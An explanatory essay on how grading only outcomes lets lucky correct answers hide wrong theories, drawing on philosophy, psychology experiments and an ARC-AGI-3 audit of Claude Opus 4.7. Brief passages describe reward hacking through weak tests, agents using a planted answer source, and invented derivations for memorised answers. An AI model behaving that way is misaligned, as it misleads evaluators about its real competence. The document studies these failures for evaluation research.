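# Lucky correct answers: how judging by results can hide and strengthen a wrong theory

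## What a lucky correct answer is and why the result alone cannot reveal it

A lucky success is a correct result that a person, an animal or a machine reaches through a wrong theory, or through unsound reasoning that happened to work. In Bertrand Russell's classic example, a man looks at a stopped clock that he believes is running. He happens to look at one of the two moments in the day when the hands are right, so he forms a true belief about the time. Russell gave the example in 1948, according to *Knowledge*, an OpenStax textbook chapter. In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) called it the "stock example" of a true belief that falls short of knowledge.

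Philosophers concluded from such cases that a belief that is true only by luck is not knowledge. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people who had good reasons for their beliefs but were still right only by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* traces similar cases back to the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, around 770 CE.

The man believes that the clock is running and that he can therefore rely on it. His theory is false, but nothing in the episode corrects it, so he catches his train and trusts the same clock the next day. An AI system can also get a right result from a wrong theory, meaning its working account of how a task works. It may state this theory in words or write it as a program, or an observer may have to infer it from the system's behaviour. Anyone who grades only the result will wrongly credit the theory.

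### Four situations, two grades

A theory can be right or wrong, and so can a result, which makes four combinations:

| | Right result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| **Right theory** | Earned success | Slip or bad luck |
| **Wrong theory** | Lucky success | Ordinary failure |

Outcome evaluation grades only the final result, such as the answer to a question, the end state of a database or the level won in a game. It has only two grades for the four situations, so an earned success and a lucky one both pass.

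The two kinds of failure also get the same grade, but a failure gives people a reason to investigate. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built around research work. Then a researcher found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%. People have less reason to examine a pass. The blog Farnam Street, which sorts decisions into a similar grid, suggests that a good outcome from a bad process may be the worst of the four, because people who get one convince themselves that they deserved it.

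There are also more than two ways to reach a correct result. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, list several: an abstraction that will transfer to new problems, a memorised pattern, a brittle rule of thumb, a long search, or many attempts with one picked out at the end. The final score is identical in every case, although what the system can do next differs.

### What one pass is worth

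How much should a pass raise an evaluator's confidence that the system understands the task? Let *u* be the share of systems that understand, *s* the pass rate of those that do, and *g* the pass rate of those that do not. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that a system which has passed understands:

us / (us + (1 − u)g)

Doctors use the same formula to calculate the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease, and *The test characteristics of a biased or ignorant diagnostician* gives it in that form.

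Suppose 20% of systems understand (*u* = 0.2) and pass 90% of the time (*s* = 0.9), while the rest pass 25% of the time (*g* = 0.25). Out of 100 systems, 18 of the 20 that understand pass, and so do 20 of the 80 that don't. Only 18 of the 38 passes, or about 47%, reflect understanding. A pass is therefore slightly more likely to be lucky than earned, even though the systems that understand pass far more often than the others.

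In practice nobody knows *u*, and the answer depends on it. If half the systems understood, 78% of those that passed would understand. The test's designer has more control over *g*. Lowering it to 0.05 while leaving *u* at 0.2 raises that share to 82%. If *g* is as high as *s*, a pass is no evidence of understanding, and the share stays at 20%.

More tests of the right kind quickly raise the probability of understanding. Each pass multiplies the odds in favour of understanding by *s*/*g*, here 3.6, so the probability is 76% after two passes, 92% after three and about 99% after five. Doctors rely on this too. *Effectiveness of strategies to increase the validity of findings from association studies* notes that for a disease affecting about one person in a thousand, one positive result leaves the probability of disease below 10% even when the test is very accurate, and that doctors raise it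 by following up with a different test, as with the ELISA and Western blot tests for HIV.

The multiplication assumes that a system without understanding that passes the first test is no more likely than other such systems to pass the second. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* treats checking it as a precondition for combining results this way.

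### Why repeating the same test adds little

A man who looks at a stopped clock only at half past four, the time it stopped, will find it right every afternoon. He could record a correct reading every day for a year without learning that the clock had stopped, but one look at five o'clock would show him.

The same thing happens with the 100 systems. Suppose the 20 that passed without understanding did so because they hold a wrong theory that fits this particular test. If the test is run five times, all 20 pass every time. The systems that understand have a 10% chance of failing each run, so only about 12 of them pass all five. The chance that a system with a perfect record understands therefore falls from 47% to about 37%. If instead the same two systems that understand fail every run, the chance stays at 47%. In both cases, five passes are no better evidence of understanding than one.

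A similar limit applies to ordinary measurement error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) analyzes a test of pass-or-fail questions whose difficulty is spread evenly. If the model answers each question twice instead of once, the variance of its average score falls by a third, and with four answers it falls by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happened to be on the test.

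Two common scores for repeated attempts are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. So pass^k is a good measure of reliability, and guessers score poorly on it. But a wrong theory that always fits the test has a pass^k of 100%.

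*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact condition for when an exam on a concept is varied enough. It defines a keystone set as a minimal set of questions that nobody can answer entirely correctly while holding any of the misunderstandings that people actually have. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so asking for one haiku exposes the mistake. For people, then, a keystone set brings *g* down to zero.

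A keystone set designed for people works for language models only if the models misunderstand things in the ways people do. Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models and found that they defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use those concepts afterwards. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the argument doesn't depend on the rates, because an exam writer who has seen only human mistakes has no particular reason to have ruled out other kinds.

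Kim and Kim propose changing the task in two ways. An evaluator can change the surface (colours, positions, irrelevant objects) but keep the underlying relation, and the system's approach should then carry over. Or the evaluator can change the relation but keep the surface, and the approach should change to match. A wrong theory may well pass one of these tests and fail the other.

How evaluators report results also matters. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) presents each problem in two ways and separates the cases where both answers are correct from those where only one is. Suppose one model gets both versions right on 75% of problems and both wrong on the rest. Another gets both right on half the problems and exactly one right on the other half. Both average 75% accuracy, but on half the problems the second model's success depends on the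 presentation.

### Where lucky successes come from

A blind guess can be correct with no theory behind it. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, call a task vulnerable to guessing when random or half-informed guesses can pass it, for instance because there are few possible answers or most options are obviously wrong. This is the only kind of luck that repetition removes. With five options, a random guesser is right one time in five, but the chance of ten correct answers in ten tries is about one in ten million, as *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates.

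A wrong theory is most likely to succeed on a task where many different theories lead to an acceptable result. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a puzzle with coloured grids in which the worked examples leave only two plausible answers: a cyan line along the top or one down the right side. A rule that narrows the answer to these two, but misses the principle that decides between them, still produces the correct grid about half the time. An interactive game can leave even more room for wrong theories, and Claude Opus 4.7 won a level while holding a wrong theory of how the game worked. Repeating the same test doesn't rule out this kind of luck, so the evaluator has to find a case where the wrong theory and the right one give different answers.

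A system may also remember the answer and invent a derivation for it. Mathematics is a natural place to look for this because solutions include written steps. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) uses the name "Miracle Steps" for jumps to a correct answer that the preceding reasoning does not support. Memory is one possible explanation for such a jump, but the jump alone does not prove it. Mohl and colleagues group memorised answers with leaked ones because in both cases the system can pass without doing the task.

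Evidence that a system had access to the answer does not show that the system used it. To test whether agents use it, Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, run them with only the permitted information, then with a source that contains the correct answer, then with a matching source that contains a wrong one. In one condition, the success rate was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one. The two sources were otherwise alike, so the gap reflects the planted answer and not the extra reading material.

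### Grading the steps as well

Process evaluation grades a system's steps or stated theory as well as its result. To do this, an evaluator needs a trace, the record of the system's actions and written reasoning during a task. The trace comes from a model working inside a harness, the software that passes it observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and harness together. The harness's memory needs particular attention when successes are lucky, because notes saved after one task can carry a wrong theory into the next.

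Traces show that some successful runs had a poor process. *ClawTrack* (2026) reports a run in which an agent got a perfect score for the task but only 0.38 for its process. The agent spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before it stumbled on the answer. Across all runs, process quality and task success had a correlation of 0.466, so they are related, but one is a poor substitute for the other.

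A messy process is not the same thing as a wrong theory, however. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, label 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs by coding agents "Lucky Passes", and by this they mean blind retries, missing checks and work done in a muddled order. An agent can retry blindly and end up with a correct account of the bug. A tidy run can rest on a false one. The term for the second problem is a flawed positive: a response marked correct whose reasoning is unsound. (Some papers call it a false positive.)

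There are good reasons not to grade every step. Anthropic has found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of actions are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate, so it often prefers to grade what the agent produced. Kim and Kim worry that a written rationale may have little connection with the decision it accompanies. They add that even a series of valid steps does not show whether the system would change its decision if the evidence changed.

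Philosophers ran into a version of this limit. Gilbert Harman proposed that knowledge must not rest on any false step in reasoning, which handles the case of the stopped clock. But OpenStax describes a driver in a district full of fake barns who happens to look at the only real one. He makes no false inference, yet he is still right by luck. Checking his reasoning would not reveal the luck, but asking him about the next barn would.

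### When a pass earns a reward

A lucky pass on a test leaves the evaluator with a mistaken opinion, and in training it can also change the system. Reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more likely when reward follows it. For a language model, the reward is a number attached to its response. *Tulu 3* (2024), on the training of open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the version in which an automatic check of the final answer sets that number. The check replaces a second model that developers would otherwise train to imitate human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) gives typical examples: running a program against unit tests, or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one.

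A fixed check avoids the errors of a learned judge. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it can fail only if a model finds solutions that pass without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak tests. This is a case of reward hacking, or scoring well by exploiting a gap between what the designer measures and what the designer wanted.

An answer can be correct even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Gazal-R1* (2025), on a model trained for medical reasoning, describes responses that reach the correct letter on a multiple-choice question through an illogical or factually wrong argument. A check of the final answer is right to accept it, but the reward then goes to the whole response, including the bad argument.

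## Early experiments on pigeons, number rules and judged gambles

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the American psychologist B. F. Skinner describes an experiment on what a reward strengthens when an animal has done nothing to earn it. He put a hungry pigeon in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five, whatever the bird was doing.

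Six of the eight birds developed a ritual so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting it. One turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made pecking movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements was noticeable before the food began to arrive.

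Skinner thought the explanation was usually obvious. The bird happens to be doing something when the food appears, so it does that thing more. The next delivery is then more likely to come while the bird is doing it again, which strengthens the habit further. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. Repetitions without food weaken the habit, so the deliveries have to come fairly close together. Skinner found intervals of 15 seconds very effective and intervals of a minute much less so.

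One bird, fed once a minute, began hopping from its right foot to its left. When Skinner stopped the feeding, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped. The hopping returned when he started the feeding again. Skinner let the habit die out a second time and restarted the food, but now the bird began walking around the cage and never hopped again. The schedule was the same each time, so the change of ritual seems to be due to chance.

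Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and wrote that a bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its behaviour and the food. He observed only this behaviour, not whether the birds held a theory about what brought the food. If a pigeon held the theory that turning brings food, every meal that followed a turn would be a lucky success for that theory.

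### What the pigeons did just before the food came

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the work with much more detailed records. They gave four pigeons free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record which of sixteen kinds of behaviour each one showed in each second after a meal.

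Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or sidled along the wall, and these activities varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, all four ended up pecking at the wall that held the feeder, and they usually kept pecking until the food came.

This is a problem for Skinner's account. If food strengthens whatever behaviour it happens to follow, birds should differ in what they do just before food. The way the pecking began is a bigger problem. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening, so food most often followed that behaviour. By Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier session. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment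 (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, calls the result a direct contradiction of Skinner's account.

Staddon and Simmelhag suggest that pigeons peck when food is due because that is how they respond to food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they were fed. They also suspect that Skinner sometimes recorded activities from early in the interval between feedings. These rarely coincided with food, so food is unlikely to have strengthened them.

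They did not think their explanation covered everything. One of their birds kept its head in the feeder before meals throughout the irregular schedule and began pecking only after the schedule changed. Skinner's hopping bird hopped right up to the moment of feeding, although hopping is not part of how pigeons eat. Skinner also stood by his account. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Upon Further Reflection*, he is "quite sure" of the observation, which he had repeated many times, and he still describes the form of the ritual as unpredictable.

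Pigeons keep up behaviour that has no effect on their food, but accidental reward is probably not the main reason. The dispute also shows why it is risky to infer a theory from behaviour. A pigeon pecking the wall looks as though it believes that pecking brings food, but it may peck only because it expects food.

### A rule that passes every test

People, unlike pigeons, can say what their theory is. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fit. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

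One first-year student, aged 19, began like this:

| Numbers | Her reason | Wason's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Fits |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the preceding number | Fits |

She then announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. Wason told her that this was wrong. She tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. After 3, 10, 17 and 0, 3, 6, she announced that the two gaps are equal, which is equivalent to her previous rule for those numbers. She then tried 12, 8, 4, the first of her sets that did not fit Wason's rule, and announced that you always add the same number. She did not try 1, 4, 9 until that rule failed, and she found the correct rule at 17 minutes.

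Every set before 1, 4, 9 had equal steps. If she had tried 1, 4, 9 first, the "yes" would have ruled out all four of her wrong rules.

She learned so little from her first four tests because each set fit both "add two" and "increasing numbers". Checking a theory against every observation, as the agent system Schema does in games with hidden rules, would not expose the mistake as long as every observation fits both rules.

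Six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced anything. The six had tried an average of 8 sets before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22. Wason also calculated the ratio of sets that clashed with the reasons a student had written down to sets that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22.

Students did not always give up a rule after hearing that it was wrong. In more than half the cases, the next set a student tried still fit the rule that Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. This reminded Wason of magic, where believers can always blame a failed spell on its pronunciation. But of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule on their next attempt. Wason suggests that the earlier confirmations had reinforced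 their rule and "blocked the notion that there might be any alternative". He adds that outside the laboratory there is usually nobody to tell people that they are wrong.

### When looking for a "yes" is sensible

Many psychologists took Wason's result as a sign of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that the students were using a strategy that usually works. They call it positive testing, which means trying cases where you expect a "yes". A positive test can refute a hypothesis perfectly well, because the answer may come back "no". Whether that can happen depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Suppose someone believes that the rule is "increasing by two":

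| True rule | The belief is | Tests that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | 2, 4, 7 (expects "no", gets "yes") |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1, 3, 5 (expects "yes", gets "no") or 4, 6, 2 (expects "no", gets "yes") |
| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1, 3, 5 (expects "yes", gets "no") |

Only in the top row are positive tests useless, and Wason had designed his task to put people there.

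Klayman and Ha also calculate which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis. Let *t* be the share of all cases that really have the property in question, and *h* the share that the hypothesis picks out. Let *z*⁺ be the chance that a positive test refutes the hypothesis, and *z*⁻ the chance that a negative test does. Then:

*z*⁺ = 1 − *t*/*h* + *z*⁻(1 − *h*)/*h*

If the hypothesis is about the right size, so that *h* equals *t*, this reduces to *z*⁺ = *z*⁻(1 − *t*)/*t*. Positive tests are then more likely than negative tests to refute the hypothesis when fewer than half of all cases have the property.

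For example, suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis picks out 100 people, of whom 60 have it. Examining someone the hypothesis picks out, which is a positive test, has a 40% chance of revealing a mistake. Examining one of the other 9,900 people has about a 0.4% chance, because only 40 of them are ill. The positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to show that the hypothesis is wrong.

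Wason's rule was not especially common by this standard, because only about one set in six is in increasing order when the numbers come from a large range. The trouble was that the hypothesis was too narrow. Sets that increase by exactly two are a tiny fraction of the increasing sets, and all of them fit the rule, so *z*⁺ is zero.

Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television is the way to advertise, when in fact any visual medium would work. Every television campaign succeeds, so the manufacturer never finds out that magazines would work too. A rule that is too narrow is good enough for someone who only wants successful campaigns, but not for someone who wants to know why they succeed. Klayman and Ha cite experiments suggesting that people favour safe cases more when they are rewarded for each success than when only finding the rule counts.

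Changing the wording of the task can help people find the rule. In an experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues called the increasing sets "DAX" and all the others "MED", instead of saying whether a set fit the rule. People then made even fewer negative tests, yet they found the rule far more often. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover, and looking for examples of MED led them to test sets that didn't fit their theory of DAX.

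### Language models on the same task

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a version of Wason's task with various number rules and up to 45 tests per game. The models mostly proposed sets of numbers that fit their current guess, and models that did this less often tended to find more rules.

The researchers then tried two remedies from research on people. One was the DAX and MED wording, and the other was an instruction to build a set opposite to the last one in some respect. Among models that reason at length before answering, the two remedies raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Among models that answer directly, the "opposites" instruction helped a little, but the DAX and MED wording made performance slightly worse.

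An experiment that changes the instructions is better evidence of cause than a correlation across models. But some models also found more rules when they reasoned at length, even though they didn't try to disprove their guesses any more often, so poor testing is only part of why models fail.

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) replaced the numbers in the 2-4-6 puzzle with words, because the original puzzle is very likely in models' training data. A model might be given "bat", "skimmer" (a bird) and "tarsier", and have to discover that the rule is "animals" when "vertebrates" fits just as well. Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75%, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Among the models without special training in reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best model solved 41%.

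Stronger models have appeared since, so these success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The games also start from examples that suggest too narrow a rule, the one situation where positive tests cannot help. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge this, and checked how each guess related to the true rule. For almost all the models, the guess was too narrow on more than half the turns. In nearly all the games that GPT-5.2-Chat failed, it had at some point considered a rule about the words themselves, such as that they all began with the same letter.

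### A first payoff that lasts

In Wason's task a "yes" was worth nothing in itself. *The Role of First Impression in Operant Learning* (Shteingart, Neiman and Loewenstein, 2013) analysed an experiment in which choices paid money. The 200 students chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times in each game. One button always paid the same amount. The other was a gamble that paid either a high or a low amount, averaging roughly the same as the first button. The screen showed only what the chosen button had paid.

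Students whose first gamble paid the low amount went on to gamble 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those whose first gamble paid the high amount. The gap was still there on the hundredth choice. The researchers call this effect outcome primacy. Chance had decided the first payoff, so two students facing the same pair of buttons could form different, lasting habits.

To explain it, they used a standard model from reinforcement learning called Q-learning. The model keeps an estimated value for each button and updates the estimate after each press:

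new value = old value + *η* × (payoff − old value)

Here *η* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The model usually presses the button with the higher value but sometimes presses the other. It also needs a starting value for each button. Modellers normally pick a fixed number, but when Shteingart and colleagues did this, the model could not account for the students' behaviour. The model could account for it when they let the first payoff replace the starting value completely.

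With a learning rate of 0.1, the first payoff normally has a weight of 0.1 in the estimate. If it replaces the starting value instead, its weight is 1. Each later press of that button shrinks the weight by a tenth in both versions, so the first payoff always counts ten times as much in the second version.

The model also implies that a false belief should be harder to unlearn when it comes from bad luck than when it comes from good luck. A student who loses the first gamble avoids that button and so learns little more about it, while one who wins keeps pressing it and getting evidence. But more evidence helps only if it could show that the belief is wrong, as Wason's student found.

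Shteingart and colleagues expected first payoffs to matter most when the two options are about equally good, as they were here, so the students lost little through their habits. PsyPost's *How first impressions can trap us into making suboptimal decisions* describes a later experiment in which one option was clearly better. The larger difference helped some people switch, but early preferences still kept others from doing so. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* (2021) used a game of risk in which the odds changed without warning, and found that people's adjustment to recent results weakened the influence of early ones.

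### Judges who know how it turned out

People often evaluate decisions that someone else made. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked whether evaluators give credit for luck even when they know everything relevant that the decision maker knew.

In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the risk was 8% in both versions.

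Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. The same students saw both versions, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the experiment probably understated the effect. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated the experiment with 692 people, compared ratings of the two versions from different people, and found the bias again.

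Baron and Hershey found the same bias with money. In one gamble, a man turns down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing. Results also affected people's ratings of a decision maker's competence and their willingness to let that person decide for them. When asked, people said they should not take the outcome into account, but they did so anyway.

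One reason may be that judging by results is a good rule that people apply too widely. Another is that an outcome draws attention to the arguments on one side, so when a patient dies, the 8% risk looks like the most important fact in the case.

Baron and Hershey say that judging by results is often fair. A physician may know things about a patient that an outsider doesn't, in which case a good result is some evidence that the physician judged the risk well. If all you know about a decision is how it turned out, the result is the best guide you have. They compare this to drawing cards from a deck, which tells you something about how many red cards it holds unless you already know the deck is ordinary. They also point out that governments don't usually set up inquiries into policies that turned out well.

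An evaluator who sees only an AI system's final answer is in the outsider's position. Once the evaluator finds a bad argument in the trace, they are no longer in that position, and a correct final answer does not make the argument better.

### Why the wrong theories lasted

These experiments suggest that a wrong theory can survive because the people who hold it run tests that cannot refute it, because people judge it by its results, or because a reward strengthens whatever behavior came before the reward.

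The best-supported explanation is that people choose tests that cannot refute their theory. Logically, positive tests, which try cases that fit the rule, cannot refute a rule that is too narrow, and people have relied on them in many experiments since Wason's. In the language model experiments, prompting a different kind of test could lead to more correct rules. But this explanation covers only theories that are too narrow, because positive tests can refute a theory that is too broad.

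There is also good evidence, including a replication with many more participants, that judges give credit for luck. It is less clear that this credit leads decision makers to keep using a bad theory, because Baron and Hershey measured what judges thought, not what decision makers did next. Their closest evidence is that people would rather hand a decision to someone whose last one turned out well. If people act on that preference, a lucky decision maker gets to use the same theory again on someone else's behalf.

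The idea that reward strengthens whatever came before it began with the pigeon experiment. That experiment gives the idea the weakest support, because the pigeons dropped the behaviour that food had most often followed. Outcome primacy is better evidence that a chance reward can have lasting effects on people, although it concerns their preference for a button rather than their theory of how the button works. Neither result settles how much reinforcement learning strengthens the bad reasoning in a language model's rewarded responses.

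## Claude Opus 4.7 wins a game level with a wrong theory

In the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, won the first level of a puzzle game with a wrong theory of what a click did. The theory failed on the second level, so there is a record of how the model responded.

The game belongs to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 hand-made games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no rules and no stated goal, and must work out both by trying things. At least two people without special training have solved each game. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues write that a model receives a 64-by-64 grid of numbers that stand for colours and a list of the actions it may take at each step. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model sees the grid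 and which level it is on, but never its score. It learns that it has won a level when the level changes. The score depends on how many actions the model takes on each level compared with people.

### Thirty-seven actions and a misread click

Anyone can play the game, ka59, on ARC Prize's *Task ka59*. It has two characters and two target outlines. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's audit of recorded games, describes how Opus understood this layout and won Level 1 in 37 actions. Opus was working from the wrong theory that a click teleported the active character. ARC Prize calls the win a coincidence because the level was forgiving enough for this mistake not to matter.

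ARC Prize does not explain what a click does, but it says that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that played the same game, noticed that the player can switch to the second character. If clicking makes that switch, Opus's mistake is easy to understand. The active character is in one place before the click and another after it, which looks like a jump.

Level 2 required the player to match shapes and push things. By then Opus's theory had become "click each target to fill it", a small step from the first version. If clicking a target teleports a character there, and a character fills the target it stands on, then clicking is enough to fill the target. Opus never recovered during the run, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, a news report on the audit, describes it as stuck in a loop of clicks.

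A player could win Level 1 with either the right theory or the wrong one, just as the first four sets of numbers that Wason's student tried fit both her rule and his. But the student eventually gave up her theory after Wason told her it was wrong, whereas Opus kept clicking in Level 2 although the clicks did not win it. Luck can explain why Opus still held the wrong theory after Level 1, but not why it kept that theory through Level 2, where the evidence against it was on the screen.

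### A correct theory that got lost

ARC Prize puts a second Opus run, on the game ar25, in the same category. By its fourth step, Opus had understood that movements are mirrored, and it used this to win Level 1. Level 2 added an axis that the player can move. Opus discovered this at step 227 but still drifted into rules that the game does not have, about punching holes and needing a flip.

ARC Prize argues that in both games the Level 1 win hid a gap in the model's understanding and made it too confident about the wrong strategy for Level 2. This fits ka59, where Opus kept a wrong theory, better than ar25. In ar25, Opus earned its Level 1 win with a theory of mirrored movement that was true but incomplete. Opus later found the missing piece, and its failure after Level 1 came from losing a correct theory.

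The two problems need different remedies. ARC Prize warns that models will carry misconceptions forward unless something explicitly checks why they won the previous level. In ka59, such a check could have caught the teleport theory after 37 actions. In ar25, the model could have explained its win correctly, passed the check and still gone wrong in Level 2.

The ka59 run, which had the lucky win, scored 2.04%, more than 13 times the 0.15% scored by the ar25 run, which had the earned one. A quick win counts for more than a slow one, whether or not the player understood the game, so anyone who saw only the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which win showed more understanding.

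### How ARC Prize found the wrong theories

ARC Prize wrote a strategy for each game to serve as the correct answer when judging the models' theories. It collected 160 replays of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 playing public games, along with the models' written reasoning. The AI coding agents Codex and Claude Code then compared the reasoning with the strategies and looked for failures. ARC Prize looked for patterns across games and across the two models, and a person checked the findings. The audit appeared on 1 May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Blog*, five weeks after the benchmark's launch.

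The most common failure was noticing what an action does without working out what it is for. In the game cd82, Opus knew by step 4 that one action rotates a container, and by step 6 it had seen another pour paint. But it never worked out that it should turn the container and then dip it to copy a target picture in the corner. In cn04, it found the right way to rotate and place a shape at step 23. It then pursued the wrong goal of making whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following a sign of progress that did not exist.

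The models also mistook the games for others from their training data, such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as Breakout, in which a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. It built a full theory of the game from a slight visual resemblance and wasted its actions testing that theory.

ARC Prize's last type of failure is winning a level without learning the game, and its two examples are ka59 and ar25. The types overlap, since the teleport theory in ka59 also began with a real effect that Opus explained wrongly. If Level 1 had been harder to win with a wrong theory, ka59 would have been another example of the most common failure.

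The audit can show that lucky wins happen but not how often, because ARC Prize does not say how many of the 160 replays contained each type of failure. A person who reviews the agents' findings by hand can reject false alarms, but may never see a lucky win that the agents overlooked. ARC Prize has published its analysis tools, so other researchers could try to count the cases.

### Opus settled too early and GPT-5.5 never settled

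Opus scored 0.18% on the benchmark's semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for official scores, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. The models failed in different ways. Opus was better at quickly working out what the controls did, but it tended to seize on a false rule and act on it. GPT-5.5 considered a wider range of ideas, so it was more likely to mention the right one but less likely to turn it into a plan.

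On ka59, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the two outlines and the second character but never committed to this interpretation. On ar25, it named the mirror effect, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed what it saw into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing it at all. A model has to settle on a theory before it can carry a wrong one into the next level, so Opus's decisiveness may have made it more prone to this failure.

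Some of the apparent difference between the two models could come from the different test setups. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the ordinary tests, so ARC Prize studied it in a separate "analysis mode" meant to make it describe more explicitly how it interpreted the game and chose what to try. A model that has to describe its interpretations may well come up with more of them.

### Did the Level 1 win cause the later mistake?

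The Decoder reports that Opus treated its win as confirmation of the teleport theory. ARC Prize suggests much the same when it calls the early win a "confident scaffold" for the wrong strategy. But the replay shows only that Opus formed the theory, won the level and then relied on a cruder version of it. Opus might have done the same without the win because it had no better theory.

The win can affect the model's later choices only through what the model reads before its next action, including the new level and any notes it has kept. Playing the game does not retrain the model, so the win was not a reward in the reinforcement learning sense either.

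Researchers would have to run an experiment to settle the question, because in ordinary runs a player reaches Level 2 only by winning Level 1. They could give one copy of Opus the record of the 37 actions, including the teleport theory, and tell it that it had won. A second copy would get the same record but be told that the game had skipped ahead to Level 2 for an unrelated reason. If, over many repeats, the first copy kept the theory longer than the second, the difference would be due to the win. A third copy could start on Level 2 with no history, to test whether that level alone would lead it to think that clicking fills targets.

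ARC Prize made no such comparison. It argues from two runs that an early win misleads a model, and only one of them, the ka59 run, began with a wrong theory.

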